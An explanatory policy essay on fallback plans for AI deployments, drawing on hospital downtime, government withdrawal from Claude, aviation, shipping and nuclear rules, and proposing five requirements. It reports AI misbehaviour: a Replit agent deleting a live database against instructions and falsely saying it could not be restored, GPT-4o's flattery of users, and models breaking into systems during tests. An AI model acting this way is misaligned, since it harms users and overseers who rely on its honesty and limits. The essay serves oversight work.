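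Hospitals have procedures for working on paper when their electronic records fail. Larsen and colleagues (2018) searched about 80,000 patient safety reports from an American healthcare system and found 76 related to such downtime. In 46% of these, staff had not followed the downtime procedures or had none to follow. The reports indicated that the procedures had worked in only 28%. Staff mostly file safety reports when something goes wrong, so the true failure rate is probably lower. Many problems involved laboratory tests, where one department may be working on paper while another waits for a message on a screen.

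Long outages are worse than short ones. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand payment, killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. These attacks disable far more than a hospital's language model, so losing only a model that drafts letters would do much less damage. But the risk would grow if the hospital also used the model to order tests and check prescriptions.

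The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, advised them in 2023 to prepare for four weeks or longer without critical technology. In that time, paper forms run out, temporary staff arrive who have never seen them, and someone has to type a month of notes into the computer afterwards. A drill that lasts one quiet night shift does not test for these problems. A hospital could learn more from a two-day drill on one ward that includes entering the records at the end.

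### The US government's withdrawal from Claude

The best-documented forced exit from a frontier model began on February 27, 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to PBS, most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon was given six months to do so because Claude was already embedded in military platforms.

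Several civilian departments complied within days. Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026) reported that the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services confirmed they would stop using Claude. FedScoop reported that civilian agencies were using Claude for tasks such as analytical reports, coding and document summaries. Employees can do these tasks more slowly by hand or with another product, so a sudden exit was inconvenient but possible.

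A federal judge paused the order on March 26, and the agency that runs government purchasing put Anthropic's models back on its platforms (GSA, 2026). An organisation that deletes its settings and test cases when it leaves will have to recreate them if it returns.

The Pentagon found leaving much harder. Its chief, Pete Hegseth, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk but, as Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) pointed out, did not explain why such a risk could stay in classified networks for another six months. The most likely reason is that the military could not immediately do without Claude. More than three months later, it was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads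 off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported on September 11, after the six months had passed, that the move was still under way.

The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. iNews24 (2026), a Korean news site citing that report, attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, including Maven, a platform for sorting and analysing intelligence. It put the delay at about two months, but six months from the order was late August, so just over five weeks fits the dates better. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) also puts the delay at more than a month, and says nobody had explained it.

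The exit therefore took about seven months, although the Pentagon had a large budget and three willing suppliers. A smaller organisation with no classified networks could probably move faster. But the Pentagon could keep using Claude while it looked for a replacement. If it had lost access overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June, it would have had to rely on an untested model or on staff who had been using Claude for that work.

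A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A bipartisan group of former officials then asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). Deployers can lose access to a model because of a dispute unrelated to how well it works, so they need an exit plan even for a perfectly reliable model. McEachran, in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), gives businesses similar advice about shutdown laws.

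### Returning to an earlier model

Sometimes the organisation only needs to stop using the latest version of a model and can stay with its developer. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when this reinforced their doubts or anger. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 to reduce the effect, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

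OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The rollback worked anyway, because OpenAI still had the earlier version and the computers to run it.

Restoring the older model did not correct the advice people had already received. Someone who had stopped taking medicine because ChatGPT's reply supported the idea would still need new advice. An agent may also keep notes between sessions, and an older model that reads a faulty model's notes can repeat the mistakes in them. The deployer should therefore restore the agent's notes and instructions to the same date as the model.

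Most deployers cannot perform this kind of rollback alone. They can often stay on a dated version of a model, but only until the developer withdraws it. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A deployer that may need to roll back should ask how long the developer will keep the previous version available, and whether that version has security weaknesses that the new one fixed. If the model is open-weight, the deployer can keep using its own copy for as long as it has computers that can run it.

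### Undoing what an agent has done

Restoring the model will not bring back a database it has deleted, so data must be rolled back separately. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a software company. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to change anything without permission. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but Replit's rollback worked when he tried it. The company's chief executive confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable, and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones.

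Here is how that case compares with three that came up earlier:

| Deletion | Surviving copy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | In Replit's rollback system | The owner restored the data |
| DataTalks.Club | With Amazon's cloud service | Amazon restored the data within 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Backups were on the deleted volume | 30-hour outage |
| Claude Opus 5 case, July 2026 | Incomplete backups | The owner recovered only part of the data |

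In the first two cases, a copy survived because another company held it where the agent could not delete it. Neither owner had arranged this as protection against an agent, so both were partly lucky. Lemkin's experience also shows why the instructions for restoring data should not come from the agent. If he had believed it, he would not have used a fallback that worked.

A company can test whether its backups are beyond the agent's reach by collecting every password and token the agent could find and trying to delete a dummy backup with each. If any attempt succeeds, the backup is not independent. Many storage services can also lock a copy for a fixed period, such as 30 days, so not even an administrator can delete it. The company then pays to keep some data it no longer wants, and it needs another way to comply if a customer asks it to erase personal information.

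Even a perfect backup lacks any data entered after it was made. If the booking service takes 1,200 bookings a day and copies its data every hour, a sudden deletion loses up to 50 bookings, or 25 on average. Undoing slow damage loses many more. If the agent has been entering wrong dates for three weeks, restoring a copy from before the first error would discard about 25,000 bookings made since then, most of them correct.

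The company can avoid this by keeping a log of every change, with the old value, the new value and the account that made it. Staff can then reverse the agent's changes without undoing anyone else's. The agent needs its own account, because if it uses an engineer's, staff cannot tell its changes from the engineer's. Staff also have to check what other people did because of the wrong dates, since a hotel, for example, may already have given the room to someone else.

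Once an action has effects outside the company's own systems, a backup cannot reverse it. The company can only try to limit or make up for the harm:

| Action | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| Sending a payment | Asking for it back, which the recipient may refuse |
| Sending an email or publishing data | Asking people to delete it, although copies may remain |
| Revealing a password | Replacing it, which does not undo any earlier use |
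| Giving advice that someone has followed | Correcting it and helping the person |
| Missing a legal or medical deadline | Requesting an extension or treating the consequences |
| Moving a machine or giving a drug | Treating any injury |

A company can make some of an agent's actions reversible by delaying them. An email held in an outbox for ten minutes can be cancelled, and so can a payment scheduled for the next morning. The delay only helps if a person or a separate program checks the queue before the actions go through. When an action can't be delayed, such as giving a patient a drug they need immediately, the check has to come before the agent acts.

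## Rules that require a fallback whatever the developer claims

Some rules in aviation, shipping and nuclear power require a fallback however unlikely an accident seems, but AI law has very few such rules.

### Aviation: assume the part will fail

Section 25.1309 of the American aviation regulations covers the systems on large aircraft. It calls a failure catastrophic if the failure would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under the current version, published in the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), each catastrophic failure condition "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure". The training company Sassofia (2024) reports that the European counterpart, CS 25.1309, sets the same two conditions.

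"Extremely improbable" means roughly once in a billion flight hours or less. Suppose an aircraft has only one hydraulic pump and can't fly without it, and the manufacturer calculates that the pump will fail once in ten billion hours. The pump easily meets the limit on probability, but the manufacturer still has to provide another way to control the aircraft.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers, says designers must assume that any single part may fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability". The agency doesn't rely on calculations alone because data on how often parts fail are rarely precise enough. It also counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so two pumps that share a power supply could count as a single point of failure.

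The FAA lets a manufacturer ignore a failure if "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" that it would not occur. The manufacturer may not use probability calculations to argue for this exception. It must be obvious to experts in general that the failure won't happen, and it is hard to call any claim about how a large language model will behave obvious in this way.

The 2024 version also limits hidden failures. If a catastrophe would take two failures, and one of them could go unnoticed for more than a flight, the manufacturer has to show that adding more protection is impractical and that the hidden failures have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. If the part that can fail unnoticed is a fallback, the 1 in 1,000 limit in effect caps its probability of failure on demand (PFD). Inspections needed to stay within the limits, previously only industry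 practice, are now mandatory.

Another rule requires a fallback in case every engine fails. The aircraft must remain controllable, and the crew must be able to land or ditch it "without requiring exceptional piloting skill or strength". In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 over New York. The pilots landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. A calculation based on independent engine failures would have made this accident seem almost impossible.

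The FAA exempts evacuation equipment, such as slides and emergency lighting, from the probability analysis because so many things can lead to an evacuation that nobody can work out how probable one is. Instead, it requires particular design features or proof of reliability. This precedent suits AI agents well because nobody can list all the situations in which a company might need to stop one.

These rules still depend on how the manufacturer classifies a failure. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the nose down because of a wrong reading from one sensor. Boeing had not classified this as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The ban on single failures therefore did not apply, and the software did not have to use a second sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI rule that applied only to "catastrophic"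 failures would have the same weakness if developers classified the failures themselves.

### Ships: a place for everyone aboard

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), first agreed in 1914 after the loss of the Titanic, bases lifeboat requirements on the number of people aboard rather than tonnage. A passenger ship on a long international voyage must carry lifeboats on each side for "not less than 50% of the total number of persons on board", although rafts may replace some of them. It must also carry additional rafts for 25% of those aboard, so a ship with 4,000 people has places for 5,000.

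The extra places matter because a leaning ship may be unable to launch the boats on one side, but they do not fully solve that problem. If the ship with 4,000 people lost all the boats on one side, it would have 2,000 places left in boats and at most 1,000 in the additional rafts. When the Costa Concordia ran aground in 2012, its list made some lifeboats very hard to launch, and 32 people died.

The form of the fallback can change with the risk. On short international voyages, lifeboats need to hold only 30% of those aboard, but rafts must hold everyone else. Large passenger ships built since 2010 must also be able to return to port after a limited fire or flood, so that passengers can often stay aboard. Neither rule lets an owner provide fewer places than there are people aboard, however well built the ship is.

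SOLAS requires tests as well as equipment. Once the passengers have assembled in lifejackets, a passenger ship must be able to launch enough boats and rafts for everyone within 30 minutes of the order to abandon ship. The crew must normally put each lifeboat in the water and manoeuvre it every three months.

Lifeboat drills have killed people. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reported in 2001 that accidents with lifeboats and their launching gear had killed 12 seafarers in ten years. Regulators kept the lifeboats, but changed the hooks and let crews lower the boats empty during drills. The same approach would suit a company whose shutdown drills disrupt its customers.

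### Nuclear power: a plan for people outside the plant

Nuclear engineers call their arrangement of successive protections defence in depth. It has five levels:

1. Prevent abnormal operation.
2. Detect and correct it if it occurs.
3. Control the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Limit the consequences of more severe accidents.
5. Protect people outside the plant from any radioactive release, for example by evacuating them.

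Greenpeace's *India's Nuclear Disaster Plans, Out-Dated and Inadequate* (2016) quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as saying that, even if the earlier levels of defence should be effective, "it would be inconsistent with defence in depth to dismiss off-site emergency plans", which are the last level.

IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), written by experts who advise the agency, explains that defence in depth is meant to compensate for human errors and equipment failures, and to protect the public if the physical barriers do not fully work. An emergency plan cannot provide that protection if it assumes the containment will hold, as the plans around Fukushima did.

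### The case for a smaller fallback

Nuclear regulation also provides the best argument against requiring a fallback for every failure. Designers cannot provide a useful fallback for some accidents, such as the sudden rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel, so they aim for "practical elimination" instead. Under the definition in a draft guide from IAEA (2022), they must show either that the sequence of events is physically impossible or, with high confidence, that it is extremely unlikely.

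Practical elimination applies only to accidents that would lead to an early or a large radioactive release, although it looks like an official version of the impossibility claim. The IAEA defines an early release as one that requires protective action outside the plant but probably leaves too little time for it to work fully. A large release is one that limited protective action could not deal with. Practical elimination therefore requires stronger prevention where the last fallback would probably fail. It does not remove the need for emergency planning for other accidents.

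Estonia's National Institute of Chemical Physics and Biophysics (2021) reports that many developers of small modular reactors (SMRs) aim for designs that need no emergency planning zone outside the site. These reactors are factory-built and contain less radioactive material than conventional ones. Having no off-site zone would spare residents the burden of emergency planning and let companies build reactors closer to the people who use the energy. The SMR Regulators' Forum (2018) accepts that the size of the zone can be scaled.

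In 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule that lets small modular reactors and other new designs base the size of their emergency planning zone on the radiation dose people might receive, instead of using the customary ten miles. The zone can end at the site boundary if the dose outside the site would stay below 10 millisieverts over four days in the accidents considered.

The case for this is strong if the reactor contains too little radioactive material to cause serious harm at a distance. Planning an evacuation that nobody could need wastes money, and carrying one out can kill frail patients. But a claim that the same harm is only less likely deserves more caution. The IAEA's advisers use a reference core damage rate below 1 in 100,000 per plant per year, with large releases at least ten times rarer. Some small-reactor developers claim figures about ten times lower still.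 By the rule of three, showing a large-release rate of 1 in 10 million per year would take about 30 million reactor-years without such a release, and the world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000.

Several small reactors on one site can also fail together. Suppose there are 12, each with a one in a million chance of a large release per year. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two have a large release in the same year is about 7 in 100 billion. If 5% of the failures come from a shared cause that affects all 12, such as an earthquake, that chance rises to about 5 in 100 million, more than 700 times higher. The IAEA's advisers warn that an emergency zone based on one reactor could be too small if several fail together. They still consider all five levels of defence valid for small reactors, but think designers of the very smallest might justify a significant reduction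 in the later levels.

A developer's claim can justify a smaller fallback if it limits the worst possible harm, and if the evidence for it covers shared causes of failure and has been examined by someone independent of the developer. For example, an AI agent that can only read public web pages does not need a system for restoring deleted databases, but an agent that can delete a database does, even if its developer says it will almost never do so.

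### What AI law demands

The table compares current and proposed AI rules by what they require for a fallback. A test of the model does not count as a test of the fallback.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Risk controls and documents, with tests of the AI system |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Same | A fallback, without a regular drill |
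| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Same | Robustness, with a fallback as one option |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Mainly documents and model tests |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Documents and incident reports |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Monitoring, an auditor and internal standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Model tests, with emergency powers to halt a model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Model tests and approval before release |
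| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Model evaluations, with power to block dangerous models |

**The EU AI Act** comes closest to a general requirement for a fallback. Articles 9, 14 and 15 cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids. These articles were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for most such systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

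Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". As in SOTIF, the provider does much of the judging. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene or stop the system with a button or similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". This wording usefully covers what happens after the stop, but the article sets no time limit and applies its measures "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 15 permits, but does not require, providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

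The booking service's coding agent would probably not be high-risk under the Act, so none of these articles would have required its override or backups. The articles could apply to an AI system that ranks emergency patients.

**The EU code of practice**, published in July 2025, helps developers of the most capable general-purpose models comply with separate duties that have applied since August 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, test their models, decide whether the risks are acceptable and report serious incidents. If the risks become unacceptable, the possible responses include restricting or withdrawing the model. The code does not require a developer to rehearse a withdrawal or show how quickly it could carry one out.

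**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents, but lets them decide which fallbacks the framework contains. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This may discourage the boldest claims that failure is impossible, but a developer that sincerely but wrongly believes its system cannot fail could still provide no fallback. The shutdown rules that California officials recommended in November would go further if legislators adopted them.

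**The White House accord** of September 2026 originally had no deadlines, but the government announced some on December 3, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By December 31, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for introducing controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They committed to minimum internal standards for these controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

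Such controls are worth having because they could have caught the break-ins during the 2026 cybersecurity tests. But they mainly detect and prevent failures, and the announced milestones include no drill for what happens after one. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

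*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the three congressional proposals would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original July version relied on model cards (descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

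Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

Blocking a model before release is prevention, like refusing to certify an aircraft. It can be very effective, but it does not help once an approved model fails in use. An order to halt the model could help then, if the company can carry it out. To match SOLAS, the law would also have to require the company to practise halting the model within a time limit.

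### Five requirements for a frontier AI deployment

The five requirements below are a proposal for filling this gap. They apply to AI agents and to models that an important service depends on. Until they become law, a customer could write them into its contract with the developer. All five apply however low a failure rate the developer claims, but a deployer may scale them down by limiting the harm the system can do. The times are starting points, and a deployer should shorten them if harm would become irreversible sooner.

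| Requirement | Trigger | Owner | Time limit | Test interval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Independent barrier** | The agent attempts an action not known to be reversible | Deployer | Before the action takes effect | Weekly, and after any change to the model or its permissions | 3,000 varied dummy commands, none of which gets through |
| **2. Safe stopped state** | The agent leaves its operational design domain, monitoring fails, or someone orders a stop | Deployer | No new actions after 60 seconds | Monthly, unannounced | Measured stopping times and a list of actions still pending |
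| **3. Capacity without the model** | The model becomes unavailable for any reason | Deployer | Before essential work is late | Quarterly, with a two-day drill each year | Amount of essential work completed in the drill |
| **4. Plan for outsiders** | The system may have harmed people or organisations outside the company | Whoever runs the system | First warning within 24 hours of discovery | Twice a year, once at a weekend | Times taken to find a planted incident and reach the contacts |
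| **5. Return to the last accepted version** | Fallback activations exceed a limit set in advance, or a serious new hazard appears | Developer keeps the version, deployer decides | 24 hours | At every model release | A timed rollback and counts of fallback activations |

**Independent barrier.** At least one protection that does not depend on the model must stand between the model and any irreversible loss. This rule comes from aviation's ban on single failures. For deletions, the protection can be a separate backup, which the deployer tests by restoring data instead of sending dummy commands. For sending customer data to outsiders, the protection must block the transfer or require approval. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the barrier's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 1 in 1,000, the figure the FAA uses for hidden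 failures.

Running 3,000 tests a week is feasible because a program can send the commands without using the model or any staff time, though companies will object that the number is excessive. Varying the commands is harder, and 3,000 copies of one command would prove little. Companies will also object that holding actions slows agents down. It does, and for some jobs, such as trading shares, waiting for approval would make the agent useless. In those cases, the deployer could instead use a fixed loss limit, which a simple program can enforce instantly.

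**Safe stopped state.** This requirement is based on SOTIF's minimal risk condition. Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains a similar requirement, to which this one adds a sixty-second deadline and unannounced drills. The most serious objection is that the drills will interrupt customers and could cause an accident. To reduce these risks, a deployer can begin with a copy of the system, then stop a small share of the real agents at a quiet hour. Sixty seconds is also too slow to prevent a sudden deletion, so the deployer still needs the barrier.

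**Capacity without the model.** SOLAS requires a place in survival craft for everyone on board. By the same principle, the deployer has to identify the essential work and be able to do all of it with staff, simpler software or another developer's model. For example, a hospital drafts 400 discharge letters a day with a model and can write 250 by hand. If 160 of the patients need their letters the same day, it has enough capacity. If 300 do, it needs a substitute model or more staff.

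This is probably the most expensive of the five requirements, because the hospital pays for skills and contracts that it may never use. The hospital might also be tempted to classify very little of its work as essential. A regulator could reduce the cost by letting hospitals share temporary staff, as long as one model's failure would not make them all need the same people at once.

**A plan for outsiders** is the equivalent of the fifth nuclear level and covers developers' own tests as well as commercial use. It should specify who contacts the affected organisations, what technical details they receive and who helps them remove any access the agent created. Companies may object that early warnings will expose them to lawsuits and that many warnings will be false alarms. A law could prevent prompt warnings from being used as an admission of fault. If a company cannot identify everyone affected,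 it would have to issue a public warning.

The 24-hour limit starts when somebody discovers the problem, so a company with poor monitoring could comply and still be months late. Anthropic, for example, was months late in discovering its models' break-ins. The exercise therefore includes a planted incident that the staff have to find for themselves.

In addition to SOTIF's monitoring after release, the deployer has to be able to return to the last accepted version if monitoring reveals a problem. Repeating every test before using a new model would be too slow, so the deployer should start the model with tighter permissions and relax them as evidence accumulates.

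Storing an old model is cheap compared with running it, and a rollback can use the computers that were running the withdrawn model. Developers will still object to the expense of keeping old models available, but the harder tasks are keeping the old version compatible with new tools and fixing security weaknesses that its successor no longer has. A developer could reasonably limit the duty to the previous version and to a fixed period, such as six months. If that version is also unsafe, the deployer has to stop the agent and rely on its own capacity to work without the model.
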